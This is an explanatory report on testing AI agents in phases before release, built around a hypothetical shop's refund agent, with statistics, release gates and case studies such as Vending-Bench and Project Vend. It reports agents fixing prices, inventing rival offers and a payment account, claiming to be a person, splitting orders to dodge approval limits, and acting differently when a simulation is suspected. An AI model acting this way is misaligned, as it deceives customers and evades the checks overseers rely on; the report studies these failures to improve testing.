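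The refund agent is harder to test in this way. Suppose gift vouchers account for 20% of live requests but only 3 of the 300 test requests. The agent could fail on 63% of voucher requests and still have a 5% chance of passing all three tests. Those failures alone would give it a failure rate of nearly 13% across all live requests, well above the 1% limit. *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2017) shows how to adjust the limit when the mix of tests differs from actual use. The shop can make that adjustment only if it knows what its customers will ask for.

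The independence assumption also fails if the shop keeps repeating a few requests. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) derives cautious estimates without it. The dangerous case is when an unreliable system is still likely to produce a clean record, as an agent would if it handled the kettle request perfectly but failed on every unusual one.

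The third requirement is what *A Formalism for Conservative Claims about Dependability* calls a perfect oracle, a check that reports a failure if and only if one occurred. If the shop's checks catch only 60% of harmful runs, 300 apparently clean tests provide only as much evidence as about 180 tests with perfect checks, and the limit rises from 1% to 1.7%. Comparing the database before and after a refund should catch nearly every wrong payment, but a language model looking for misleading statements to customers will miss more failures.

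A clean record also applies only to the version of the system that was tested. Bishop and Povyakalo note that engineers who find a failure in a protection system correct the software and restart the tests from zero. A shop that adjusts its agent's instructions every week may never collect 3,000 clean tests of the same version.

### Making the rare event more common

If a developer cannot run enough ordinary tests, it can make the rare event happen more often and then correct the estimate to account for this. One way is multilevel splitting, which needs a score that shows how close a run is to the event. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) explain in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* why such scores are hard to find for agents. An agent either deletes important data or doesn't, so the outcome alone doesn't show how close a run came. The ideal score would be the probability,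 at each moment, that the agent will eventually delete the data, but at the start of the run that probability is what the tester is trying to estimate.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) applies splitting to the simpler problem of estimating how often a small language model ranks a particular token first, using a score from the model's internal calculations. The probabilities ranged from one in a billion to one in 100,000. The method was generally less biased than the best alternative, which tended to overestimate rare probabilities. Overestimates may be preferable in a safety review, where missing a real risk is worse than a false alarm.

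Yang and colleagues use importance sampling, which does not need such a score to define the event. They change the model's weights so that the event becomes more common, sample from the changed model, and count each run in proportion to how likely it was under the original:

$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \Phi(y_i)\, \frac{p(y_i)}{q(y_i)}$$

Here $\Phi(y_i)$ is 1 if the event occurred in run $y_i$ and 0 otherwise, $p$ is the run's probability under the original model, and $q$ is its probability under the changed one. If the change made a run a thousand times more likely, an event in that run counts as a thousandth of an event. The estimate can be badly wrong if the changed model rarely produces some of the ways the event normally happens.

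For one group of events with probabilities from one in ten million to one in a billion, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, counting the training it requires. The tests covered text generated by models with at most 2.6 billion parameters, not agents using tools. The method also requires access to the model's weights, which a shop renting a commercial model lacks. For failures this rare, the shop needs protection outside the agent, such as a payment system that blocks a second refund on the same order.

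## Moving from simulation to limited real use

A clean sandbox record lets the shop estimate an upper limit on how often the refund agent pays the wrong person, but only under sandbox conditions, where staff or language models play the customers and no money moves. The shop still needs to learn how the agent performs with real customers and real payments, while keeping mistakes few and cheap. It can do this by making one part of the setting real at a time, leaving the parts where a mistake costs money until last.

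### Six testing phases

*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent safety and security, recommends a sequence of phases that suits the shop with small changes.

The shop first replays old requests that staff have already settled, giving the agent access only to copies of the records. It measures how often the agent's decision matches the audited one. Qi and colleagues advise keeping a growing collection of known failures and near misses, and holding everything except the agent fixed, including tool versions and search results. A new failure then probably comes from the latest change to the agent. Replays suit single decisions, such as the policy check, better than whole conversations, because the agent may ask a question that nobody asked at the time, and the recording won't contain an answer.

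In simulation, a language model plays the customer and the agent works on a database that the tester built. The shop can create situations that don't appear in its records, such as a payment service that times out, and run thousands of them. It measures completed refunds and serious errors separately.

In the sandbox phase, the agent works in a copy of the shop's software, with the permissions it will have later but no connection to the bank or to customers' inboxes. Staff play the customers, and some of them try to cheat. Qi and colleagues suggest two sandboxes, one to test whether the agent attempts anything unsafe and the other to test whether an attacker can get it past its restrictions. If the agent tries to pay $150 and is blocked, that is a failure only in the first kind of test.

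Next, the agent runs in what engineers call shadow mode. It reads live requests and drafts replies and payments that are never sent, while staff handle the customers as usual. The shop compares the drafts with what staff did and learns the real mix of requests, such as how many involve gift vouchers.

Shadow mode doesn't test how a conversation would develop if the agent were running it. If the agent would have asked for an order number but the clerk asks for an email address, the customer answers the clerk, and the agent's next draft continues the clerk's conversation. The shop is testing each action from states that people reached, so it still relies on the transport assumption.

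In a small supervised release, the agent serves some real customers, and staff approve every payment. The shop should score the agent's proposals as they were before any corrections. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) warns that people may sometimes supervise a pilot more closely than the final deployment, which could hide problems. For example, if a clerk switches a payment to the right account without recording the change, the shop's records show a correct refund and not the agent's mistake. Clerks may also approve proposals too readily. The shop can check this by adding a few proposals that it knows are wrong and blocking those payments even if a clerk approves them.

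In the wider release, the agent pays small refunds on its own. Staff see the exceptions and a random sample, and the shop watches for sudden changes in refunds, complaints and refused actions.

### Release gates for the refund agent

In the sample gates below, a serious error is a payment to the wrong person, a second payment for the same order, or a payment that the policy forbids. Passing an easy case to staff wastes time but isn't a serious error. Qi and colleagues similarly set hard limits on severe harm and broken rules, and let developers improve success rates, speed and cost within those limits.

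| Phase | What the agent can touch | What opens the next phase | What sends the agent back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded cases | Copies of old requests and records | The right decision on 95% of 500 audited cases, with no serious errors | Any repeat of a past serious error |
| Simulation | An invented shop with simulated customers | No serious errors in 3,000 varied requests | A serious error |
| Sandbox | A copy of the shop's software | No serious errors in 300 conversations with staff, including 100 attempts to cheat | A serious error, or any action that reaches a live system |
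| Shadow mode | Live requests, read-only | No serious errors in drafts for 1,000 requests | A serious error, or a common type of request that earlier tests left out |
| Supervised release | Real customers, with staff approving payments | No serious errors in 500 proposals, and staff catch every planted error | A serious error, even if staff stop it |
| Wider release | Payments of up to $100 per order and $1,000 a day | A month without a serious error before each increase in the agent's share of requests | A serious error, or an unexplained jump in refunds |

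After a serious error, the shop adds the case to its recorded cases, repairs the agent and restarts testing from those. The shop can rerun the early phases overnight, but the live phases take much longer, so it has good reason to find errors early.

By the rule of three, the clean records in the table give 95% upper limits on the failure rate of 0.1% in simulation, 1% in the sandbox, 0.3% in shadow mode and 0.6% in the supervised release. The live gates are looser than the simulation gate because real cases are scarce. A shop with 10,000 refund requests a year gets about 27 a day, so 1,000 requests in shadow mode take five weeks. A smaller supervised release exposes fewer customers to the agent's mistakes but takes longer to reach 500 requests. It takes three months if the agent handles a fifth of all requests, and two and a half years if it handles only 2%.

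The shop can work backwards from the loss it is willing to accept. At an error rate of 0.6%, the first 1,000 unsupervised payments would include about six serious errors, which would cost at most about $600 with a $100 limit per payment. If that is too much, the shop can lower the limit or lengthen the supervised release. The daily limit caps a single day's loss whatever the true error rate is, so it protects the shop even if the tests were badly misleading.

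The payment system should apply these limits to the total of all payments on each order. Reid and colleagues describe a fictional stock-ordering agent that splits its orders into purchases of $9,999 because orders above $10,000 need approval. A refund agent could split a $150 refund in the same way.

Repeated attempts weaken any gate. Suppose the agent's true rate of serious errors is 1% and the gate requires 300 clean runs. The agent passes by luck about 5% of the time. If the shop rewords the instructions after each failure, without making the agent any safer, and tries ten times with fresh requests, the chance of passing at least once is

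$$1 - (1 - 0.99^{300})^{10} \approx 0.40$$

written here as one minus the chance that all ten attempts fail. To keep the overall risk near 5%, a shop that allows itself ten attempts needs about 530 clean runs in each. It should also record every failed attempt, because the final clean record looks the same either way.

### Published schemes and government guidance

Qi and colleagues group their phases under three gates. The gate for recorded cases requires no new failures on critical cases and no broken rules. The gate for simulation and sandbox tests limits severe harm and successful attacks. Their example limit for severe harm is 0.1%, a rule of thumb they attribute to "many teams" without citing a source. The gate for shadow mode and limited live use requires few anomalies and an automatic return to the previous version after a violation.

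Reid and colleagues at the Gradient Institute in Australia wrote guidance for organisations that run several agents together, because agents that behave safely alone may not do so as a group. They propose starting with simplified simulations, then moving to a realistic sandbox and a limited pilot, followed by a monitored full deployment. If a result disagrees with one from an earlier stage, they say the organisation should investigate before going further.

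They also suggest a safety factor to make up for an imperfect simulator. If the agent fails at rate $p$ in simulation, the organisation plans for a rate of $n \times p$, with a larger $n$ when it trusts the simulator less. They give no values for $n$. In the customer-service comparison by Zhou and colleagues, the agent failed 22% of its runs with the most favourable simulated customer and 36% with people, a factor of about 1.6. Multiplying an observed rate of zero still gives zero, so after a clean record the shop should multiply the upper limit on the failure rate instead. After 300 clean runs that limit is about 1%, and a factor of three would raise it to 3%. A safety factor doesn't help if simulated failures are unrelated to real ones, which may have been the case for safety violations in one of the robot studies.

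*AI Assurance* (Badagi, Sen et al., 2026), by staff at the software consultancy Thoughtworks, uses "layers" in a different sense. Its five layers test fixed software checks, single components, one agent, several agents and the result for the business. Each layer covers more of the system than the last, but none specifies how much access the agent has to real customers, so the shop could use all five within its sandbox phase. The paper argues that scores from the lower layers cannot predict whether the agent will achieve the user's goal. The comparisons of stage tests with full runs partly support that view, although product estimates were close for some tasks.

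*Testing, evaluation, and validation frameworks*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, lists tests of single parts, connected parts and whole workflows, followed by shadow mode. It also recommends stricter approval for riskier changes. For example, a reworded greeting might need only automatic tests, while a higher payment limit would need the business owner's consent. AWS tells teams to rehearse returning to an older version, because otherwise they may discover missing permissions or incompatible tools during an emergency. For the refund agent, the rehearsal should include handling payments already under way, since restoring the old software doesn't recover the money.

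The international call for release criteria that fit the agent, mentioned earlier, is called "validated deployment". Under this approach, agent developers would build the tests, deployers would decide how much autonomy to grant, and independent evaluators would check the results. It also covers updates and withdrawal, so approval is not a one-time decision.

| Scheme | What changes from step to step | How specific the release condition is |
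|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | Realism and access to real systems | Three gates, with one example figure |
| Reid and colleagues | Realism and possible harm | Agreement with earlier results |
| Badagi and colleagues | How much of the system each test covers | Measures for each layer, with goal completion as the final gate |
| AWS | Test coverage, then live requests | Approval according to risk |
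| Validated deployment | The autonomy granted | Left to the deployer |

All five are recommendations based on engineering experience. Most of their advice is sensible, but none of them shows that agents released in this way fail less often.

Government guidance leaves much of the detail to the organisation. Under the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, systems should meet minimum performance levels and stay within risk limits, and organisations should decide explicitly whether to deploy them. China's AI Safety and Governance Framework 2.0 bases a system's safety classification on how critical its use is, how capable it is and how widely people use it. Singapore's Government Technology Agency has a framework specifically for assessing agents' risks based on what they can do.

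The EU AI Act goes further for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 60 requires a formal process for testing them in real conditions, including registration, participants' consent and plans for withdrawal. A refund agent would probably fall outside that class, but the shop would still need to follow consumer and data-protection law in its live phases, including customers' right to a refund.

### Adding physics, then hardware

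If an agent does well in one phase and badly in the next, the likely cause is whatever changed between them. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PhyAgentOS*, base a test programme for robots on this idea. Their system separates a planning agent from the software that controls a robot's movements. They test it first in video games, where commands work exactly as given, then in simulations with physics and delays, and finally on real robots. They keep the planning layer the same throughout and argue that this lets them trace any drop in performance to a specific layer.

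These results don't isolate the effect of adding physics, because the tasks and models also changed. The system completed 22% of its tasks in the farming game Stardew Valley. In a simulated set of tabletop tasks with physics, it completed between 75.5% and 98.6%, depending on the model that controlled the arm. The tabletop tasks were much shorter and used models trained for that kind of work, so the higher rates don't mean that physics made the work easier.

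Even the games did not completely isolate planning. In Minecraft, a separate model turned the agent's sub-goals into key presses and mouse movements, so either model could cause a failure.

In the simulation phase, when a robot failed a household task, a checking component examined the evidence and could let the robot continue with a new instruction. This raised success rates by 7 to 9 percentage points for three control models, though some of the gain may come from having another try.

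There is little evidence from real robots. Liu and colleagues describe tests of whether the system rejects incompatible settings, blocks unsafe movements and stops quickly in an emergency, but they report no results for these tests and no task-completion rates. They list 19 robots and mark six as tested. They mark the Franka FR3 arm as untested, although they describe it as the main robot for handling objects.

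A shop can compare test phases by running the same requests with the same agent and changing one thing at a time. Suppose the agent completes 90% of 200 requests when a language model plays the customer, and 75% when staff play the same customers in the same sandbox. The change in who plays the customer is then the likely cause of the drop. If the shop had also switched to a new payment system, it would need another test to find out which change mattered.

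### From a simulated vending machine to a real shop

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, has run business agents both in simulation and with real customers. In its current simulation, described in Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent runs a vending machine for one simulated year, setting prices, ordering stock and dealing with suppliers, some of whom try to exploit it. The main score is an average over five runs.

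Simulation exposed serious misconduct by agents without harming any real business. *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2026), a talk by one of the company's founders, describes agents that fixed prices with competitors and invented rival offers when bargaining with suppliers, though nobody had told them to do either.

In a limited, supervised release in 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers by chat. People restocked the fridge, and the agent's email tool could not send real emails, so part of the sandbox remained in place.

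The business lost money. The agent sold metal cubes for less than they cost, told customers to pay into an account it had made up, and let people talk it into discounts. After one customer pointed out that nearly everyone qualified for the staff discount, the agent said it would end discount codes, then offered them again within days. It also once claimed to be a person who would deliver orders in a blue blazer.

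A simulation could have caught some of these errors. A program can easily compare an item's price with its cost or check a payment account against the real one. It is harder to simulate hundreds of customers who enjoy tricking an agent and share what works.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) covers the next version, which used newer Claude models, better tools and stricter procedures. The agent now had to research costs and delivery times before quoting a price, which Anthropic considers one of the most effective changes. Weeks with losses became rare. Because the models, tools and procedures all changed, the results don't show how much each contributed.

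Anthropic also added a second agent as a manager. Discounts then fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. A release gate that counted only discounts would have shown a large improvement. The refund agent's gates should therefore cover every way it can give money away, including vouchers and credits.

Other failures would have been hard for a tester to anticipate. The agents were ready to agree a fixed price for onions to be bought months later, until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Anthropic concluded that simulations "only get you so far".

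Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes seven real vending machines run by AI agents, with more than 500 users. None of the agents made a meaningful profit, even though staff regularly stepped in. One agent sold a customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000 during a promotion, and cancelled orders from the promotion only after someone asked whether the business could afford it. Another drafted an email asking the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to license algorithms to the vending business, but a human reviewer stopped it. Supervision helped in both cases, but in the first it came after orders had been placed, so the business had to cancel them.

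In PYMNTS's *AI Agents Do Well in Simulations, Falter in Real-World Shopkeeping Test*, Petersson says that models behave very differently in real life. The Vend results fit that view but don't measure the difference, because the real businesses differed from the simulated ones in many ways. For example, the real customers, many of them employees of AI companies, were unusually keen to cause trouble.

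Live results can be hard to interpret even when compared only with each other. Andon Labs replaced Gemini with GPT as manager of a café in Stockholm, and the café seemed to do better. But Gemini had run it during the publicity around its opening, so the two models faced different conditions. A shop can avoid this problem by running the old and new versions of its refund agent at the same time and assigning customers to them at random.

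The café also shows how a limited release can hide gaps in its own coverage. When the company asked GPT to justify the opening hours, GPT answered that the café made no sales outside them, but the café had never been open at those times. Similarly, if the shop sends only card refunds to its agent during the supervised release, the results will not show how the agent handles vouchers.

Petersson describes how Andon Labs studies rare live failures repeatedly by copying a real business at a chosen moment, including the agent's history, and continuing it in simulation. After an agent running a radio station agreed to play a song associated with Nazi marches, the company used this method to repeat the request 25 times for each of several models. Grok 4.3 played the song in over 90% of trials and Gemini 3.5 Flash in about half, while Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 never did. Even with no failures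 in 25 trials, the 95% upper confidence limit on a model's failure rate is about 11%.

Real histories may also make the simulation less obvious to the model. In an ordinary Vending-Bench run, Anthropic's model Fable considered refusing a customer's refund for a faulty product because nobody real would suffer. Petersson reports that models seem to suspect a simulation much less often when they start from a copy of a real business, especially in the first few turns. The refund agent's tester could do the same with saved cases from the supervised release, after removing customers' personal details.

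### Driverless cars on freeways

Waymo's driverless cars have had far more real-world use than any refund agent. The company has published analyses in which its cars had fewer injury crashes per mile than comparable human drivers. Only a large release can produce such evidence, because injury crashes are too rare for a small pilot to measure their rate.

A good average can hide a specific weakness. For example, several of one company's driverless cars might enter a stretch of freeway closed for construction without anyone getting hurt.

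The company's crash figures could stay excellent even if its vehicles sometimes entered closed roads, because closures are uncommon and an injury count leaves out dangerous manoeuvres that hurt nobody. A release gate therefore needs to count events like these as well as injuries.

An agent can return to an earlier phase for just part of its work. The company in this example could take its cars off freeways and keep them running on city streets. If the refund agent starts mishandling vouchers, the shop can send voucher requests back to staff while the agent continues with card refunds. This works only if the fault is confined to those requests and the shop can reliably separate them from the rest.

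### What is known about actual practice

There is much more advice on testing agents than evidence of how developers actually test them. AWS lists common weaknesses, including skipping shadow mode, measuring quality only at release and never rehearsing a return to an older version. Badagi and colleagues write that most organisations discover failures between interacting agents mainly in live use. Neither source gives figures, so these accounts are useful as a checklist but can't establish how common each practice is.

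No controlled study appears to have compared failures after release between agents tested in phases and agents tested only end to end. Such a study would need to give both groups the same testing budget, since any benefit might otherwise come from doing more tests. The groups would also need tasks of similar difficulty and the same definition of a serious failure.

It would be difficult to show that phased testing reduces serious errors in live use, because detecting the difference could take a very large number of requests. Suppose phased testing halves the rate of serious errors from 0.3% to 0.15%. An ordinary comparison would need nearly 16,000 live requests in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Together, the two groups would need more than three years of the shop's refund requests. This calculation also assumes that the requests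 are independent, but requests handled by the same agent are all exposed to its faults. A convincing trial would therefore need many agents, built by different teams and assigned at random to the two methods.

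## What stage tests miss in open-ended work

Suppose the refund agent does well and the shop gives it the bigger job of keeping customers satisfied. It can now send replacements, change deliveries and offer vouchers as well as give refunds. It also passes some of the work to two other agents, one for stock and one for shipping. A customer with a cracked kettle might want her money back, a new kettle by Saturday, or only an apology. The shop can no longer list the sub-goals that every case must reach, so it can't write a stage test for each sub-goal.

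Mirto and colleagues describe five mismatches between the assumptions of ordinary software testing and the behaviour of AI agents, concerning repeatability (which their review calls "determinacy"), decomposition, specification, environment and time. Testers of control systems and distributed software have long dealt with some of these problems, such as changing surroundings and unpredictable timing. The review regards three features as particular to agents: an open-ended choice of actions, ordinary language in place of formally specified interfaces, and a memory that changes their behaviour as they work.

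The review started from 4,767 database records and a few dozen papers found by other means, and kept 262 papers published between January 2019 and March 2026. It gave each one a main subject:

| Main subject | Papers |
|---|---|
| Behaviour on tasks | 105 |
| Safety | 61 |
| Several agents together | 47 |
| Evidence for regulators | 35 |
| Validity over time | 14 |

Of the 105 papers on behaviour, 97 contributed a benchmark. One person chose the papers, so the selection may be skewed, but a second person sorted all 262 independently and agreed on the main subject of 86%. The counts don't measure how good the methods are. Only 40 of the 262 papers studied systems whose memory lasts from one session to the next, and 209 studied systems that did not adapt at all. The shop's new agent is therefore unlike most of the systems researchers have tested.

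### Different treatment for the same complaint

Pass^k measures how reliably an agent completes a fixed task. It is less useful when two runs succeed in different ways. Suppose two customers report the same cracked kettle. One writes politely and gets $40 back, while the other threatens to post a bad review and gets $40 back plus a $20 voucher. Both amounts are within the agent's limits and both customers are satisfied, so both cases pass even though the shop is now rewarding threats.

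Mirto and colleagues give a similar example and conclude that testers have to define how much variation is acceptable. The shop could write one complaint in ten ways, run each version several times and compare what the customers receive. It might accept either a refund or a replacement, but not a difference in value of more than $5. A tester can't detect unequal treatment from a single trajectory, however carefully they divide it into stages, so this test has to compare groups of cases. Seshadri and colleagues found the gap between dialects only through such a comparison.

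### What gets lost in a handoff

Integration tests cover a limited set of interactions through fixed interfaces. The shop's agents hand work to each other in ordinary sentences, without a required format to ensure they include everything that matters.

Suppose the customer asks for a replacement and mentions that she is moving house on Friday. The refund agent approves the replacement and tells the shipping agent to send one kettle for her order. The shipping agent sends it to the address on file, where it arrives the following Monday. The checkpoints for approval, stock and dispatch all pass because none of them covers her move on Friday.

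*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a real failure of this kind. One agent learned from a tool's documentation that a login needed a phone number, not the email address that a supervising agent had supplied. It did not pass this on, and the login failed. The study examined seven systems and sorted their failures into 14 types under three headings: poor specification or system design, breakdowns between agents, and mistakes in checking the work or deciding when to stop. According to *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), one analysis put about 42% of the failures under the first heading and 37% under the second. Those systems used models from 2024 and 2025, so the proportions may differ now.

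The list of failure types also depends on how the agents are set up. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) compares that list with failures among agents that have separate owners and private information. Some failures occur only when agents have separate owners, while others, such as an agent repeating a step, require a shared process. A checklist copied from another kind of system may therefore cover the wrong failures.

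A failed login produces an error message, but *MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for multi-agent systems, finds that faulty runs often finish without any hard error signal. An agent that receives faulty information from another may have no reason to doubt it, so it does its own part correctly and passes the fault on.

Discussion between agents can also create new faults. Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, analysed 3,211 failed runs in which agents discussed a problem over several rounds. Failing to correct an error or settling on a wrong answer together was more common than isolated mistakes in the first round, and many failures appeared only after the agents had seen one another's answers. A stage test that gives each agent its question alone would end before that point. The collection contains only failures, though, so it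 can't show how often discussion helps.

Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) measured a handoff problem more precisely in *Worse Together*. In one of their four simulated settings, several people each have a personal assistant, and the assistants arrange a shared food order or trip. One person makes a specific request, such as ordering only a side dish. A single agent serving the whole group honoured the request about twice as often as separate assistants that could message each other.

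The request often reached the right assistant too late. In 94–99% of the team runs that ended in an order or booking, depending on the model, someone had sent the request to the assistant that placed the order or booking. But that assistant had the message in its context at checkout in only 47–67% of these runs, because it could check out with messages still waiting. The final order met the request 56–68% of the time when the message was present and 19–36% of the time when it was missing.

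A stage check can catch this kind of failure if the tester knows where to put it. A checkpoint for "request read before checkout" would have exposed the fault, whereas nearly every run would have passed one for "request sent".

The researchers then reran failed runs with different rules:

| Rule for the rerun | Request honoured, Claude Opus 5 | Request honoured, Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 45.5% | 30.3% |
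| Only a lead assistant can check out | 47.4% | 29.4% |
| Nobody can check out with unread messages | 73.1% | 62.3% |
| The same block, plus notes on each item and confirmation from its owner | 78.9% | 72.0% |

A common response to failures between agents is to narrow their permissions. When the researchers tried this, limiting who could check out made almost no difference, but limiting when they could do it helped a great deal. The shop could similarly stop the shipping agent from sending a parcel until it has read every message on the case. This would fix the Friday problem only if those messages included the customer's own words.

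Agents can fail even when they have the information they need. Another of the four settings is a fully booked clinic, where agents must find same-day appointments for urgent patients by moving routine ones. In some scenarios, the facts about a patient arrived over several calls. When teams of Claude Opus 5 agents failed to book a patient in time in those scenarios, the agent handling the case had all the facts at its last action 57% of the time. It often booked a later day instead of moving a routine appointment. Giving every agent stricter booking rules and telling it to act on what other callers said and to book before ending the call raised the success rate across all the clinic scenarios from 70.5% to 95.3%. The single agent reached 84.3% without those instructions.

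Letting agents message each other did not help either. Opus 5 teams whose agents shared patient notes but could not message each other did 11.5 percentage points better than teams whose agents could.

### When nobody checks the whole

Dividing work among agents can also leave no one responsible for part of it. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team made up of a manager and eight programmers. Both the single agent and the team had to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The manager split the work into eight modules and gave one to each programmer.

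The program had two goals: to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and to keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. No program could meet both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, so treating the 27 patients needed for the first goal would bring the average across all 100 to at least $1,445. The budget allowed for only 14 treatments. The agents knew both goals and had to decide how to trade them off.

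With Claude Mythos Preview, the team's programs caught 59 percentage points fewer of the sepsis cases than the single agent's did. The gap was 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, a news recommender that had to balance misinformation against page views, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other four models ranged from 12 to 17. Developers therefore can't predict how a team of agents will behave from tests of one agent, or from the same team's results on a different task.

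Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. They had a language model read the logs and record whether any agent tested the complete program, noticed harm to patients and tried to fix it. Across all the models, the single agent scored 24 points higher than the team. After the researchers adjusted statistically for these three behaviours, the difference fell to 4 points.

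This is good evidence of the cause, but not proof. The researchers did not assign the behaviours at random, and the model that read the logs also had each run's outcome. On the news task, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the five models.

Scoring the eight modules separately would probably not have revealed the problem, because a module can meet its specification while the complete program sends too many sick patients home. The study also tried something close to a release gate on each module, in which a programmer could not finish until a reviewer approved the work. It tested separate reviewers, fellow programmers and the manager in this role. None of these arrangements reliably solved the problem, even when reviewers had instructions to consider the safety of the whole system.

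In the most reliable remedy, the manager wrote a document stating the safety requirements for the whole system, and one programmer became safety lead, with authority to change any file. This brought the sepsis results back to the single agent's range. On the news task it worked for most models, but Opus 4.6 remained 8 points behind. All the models came from Anthropic. The standard was the single agent's choice, which may not be the right one for a hospital.

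This result complicates the case for narrower permissions. The programmers tended to stay within their assigned modules even when they saw harm that a single agent would have dealt with. Tight limits reduce the damage one agent can do, but they can also leave no agent able to fix a fault. The shop might keep strict limits on payments and give one agent the power to halt any case. The study did not test this power, which is weaker than the one the safety lead had.

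The sepsis results also support testing whole trajectories, because the serious failures appeared only when someone ran the complete program on patient data. For the shop, this means following a case across all three agents, from the first complaint to the delivered kettle, and checking what the customer ends up with. Reid and colleagues give another reason to test the agents together. Agents built on similar models can share a weakness, so a second agent may approve the first one's mistake.

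### Goals without a checkable end

A refund ends with a payment record, but no equivalent record shows that an agent has kept customers satisfied. A customer who is happy on Tuesday may be angry by Friday because the replacement leaks. The agent could also satisfy nearly everyone by giving away too much. If the shop measures satisfaction by ratings alone, an overly generous agent will look better than a fair one. Mirto and colleagues note that agents can appear safe while exploiting loopholes in vaguely worded goals.

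In a third set of tasks, Srinivasan and colleagues had agents write consulting proposals. Some of the ten requests were harmless, such as managing waste at a car plant, while others asked for help with predatory lending or avoiding sanctions. No database could show whether a proposal was acceptable, so a Claude model read each one five times and scored it from 1 to 7 for ethics and for business value.

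Teams of Claude Opus 4.1 agents scored lower on ethics than a single agent. Opus 4.7 showed some gaps, and the other models smaller ones. Adding an independent ethics lead raised the Opus 4.1 teams above the single agent. A checklist of sub-goals could easily have missed the original problem, because a proposal can describe the client's needs, set out a plan and estimate costs while recommending a way round the law.

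Scores like these are useful for comparing two versions of an agent but harder to use as a release gate. Nobody knows whether an average of 5.2 out of 7 is good enough, and a judge from the same model family as the agent may miss the same mistakes. The shop will need people to read complete cases and decide whether they would have been content to handle them that way. Two members of staff should first grade the same cases separately. If they disagree on a fifth of them, requiring 95% of cases to be acceptable means little, because the result depends on who grades them.

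The shop can still specify part of the job. Engineers rarely know an agent's exact steps in advance, but they often know what it must do, what it must never do and when it must ask for help. Mirto and colleagues propose writing these down in a form that a program can check, without prescribing the rest of the route. Rules for the shop's agent might include:

- Check what this customer has already received before offering anything more.
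- Never promise a delivery date that the shipping agent has not confirmed.
- Pass any report of an injury to a person.
- Save a policy in memory only with its date and source.

Such rules catch only the failures that somebody thought of. The review cites a recent health benchmark that penalises only the unsafe answers clinicians had recorded in advance. It also cites research in which doctors tested chatbots with patients' questions and found that different models failed on largely different questions. Rules drawn from one model's mistakes may miss those of its replacement.

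Narrowing the agent's job is a more dependable solution if the shop can accept the limits. The shop could let the agent choose between a refund, a replacement and a voucher of up to $20, and send everything else to staff, rather than ask it to satisfy customers in general. A program can check the record of each outcome, so stage tests become useful again. But staff must then handle the unusual complaints, which may be the ones the shop most wanted help with.

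### Surroundings that include other agents

A stage test normally runs one agent in an environment that only the agent changes. The live shop may have fifty conversations open at once. If five kettles remain in stock, the agents in twelve of those conversations can each see that number and promise a kettle. All twelve promises would be correct in a test that runs the conversations one at a time.

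*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) demonstrates this effect. Groups of nine agents chose between services with limited capacity. In some groups all nine agents received the same number in their prompts, and in others they received different numbers. Both conditions used the same full set of prompts, grouped differently. In two of the models tested, the agents chose each service at almost the same rate in both conditions, but groups whose agents had different numbers wasted much less capacity. A tester who examined the agents one by one would have seen almost no difference between the conditions.

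Agents can also do worse simply because there are more of them. In another *Worse Together* setting, agents acting for researchers shared a limited computing budget and had to decide which jobs to run. Teams of Claude Opus 5 agents achieved 30% of the best possible value, while a single agent serving everyone achieved 64%. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share of agents that took any action fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. Paliskara and colleagues chose tasks that each model could handle individually, so the shortfall came mainly from poor coordination.

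Adding a lead agent to the Claude teams improved results at every team size, both when only the lead could change jobs and when it could only give advice. The improvement therefore did not depend on taking permissions away from the other agents.

An average can hide which participants do worse. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026) describes a route-choice experiment with mixed groups of people and agents. These groups had lower total costs than all-agent groups, but when agents were the majority, they had higher costs than the people did. The paper recommends testing whole populations of agents and reporting costs separately for each kind of participant. As more customers send their own agents to complain, the shop should check whether those customers get worse offers than people who write for themselves.

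A sandbox can reproduce some of this if the tester runs many conversations against one shared database. It can't reproduce every mix of customers, stock and outside agents, which is the reason to monitor after release. The shop's monitor could check every minute whether more kettles have been promised than are in stock, and alert staff if so.

Mirto and colleagues distinguish two jobs a monitor might do. One is to block any single action that breaks a firm rule, such as a second payment on one order, which it should do immediately. The other is to track the rate of bad actions and trigger new tests when it rises. Establishing a rate takes time. In the review's constructed example, 2 of an agent's 25 recommendations were unsafe, a rate of 8%. Even if the 25 were independent, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 25%.

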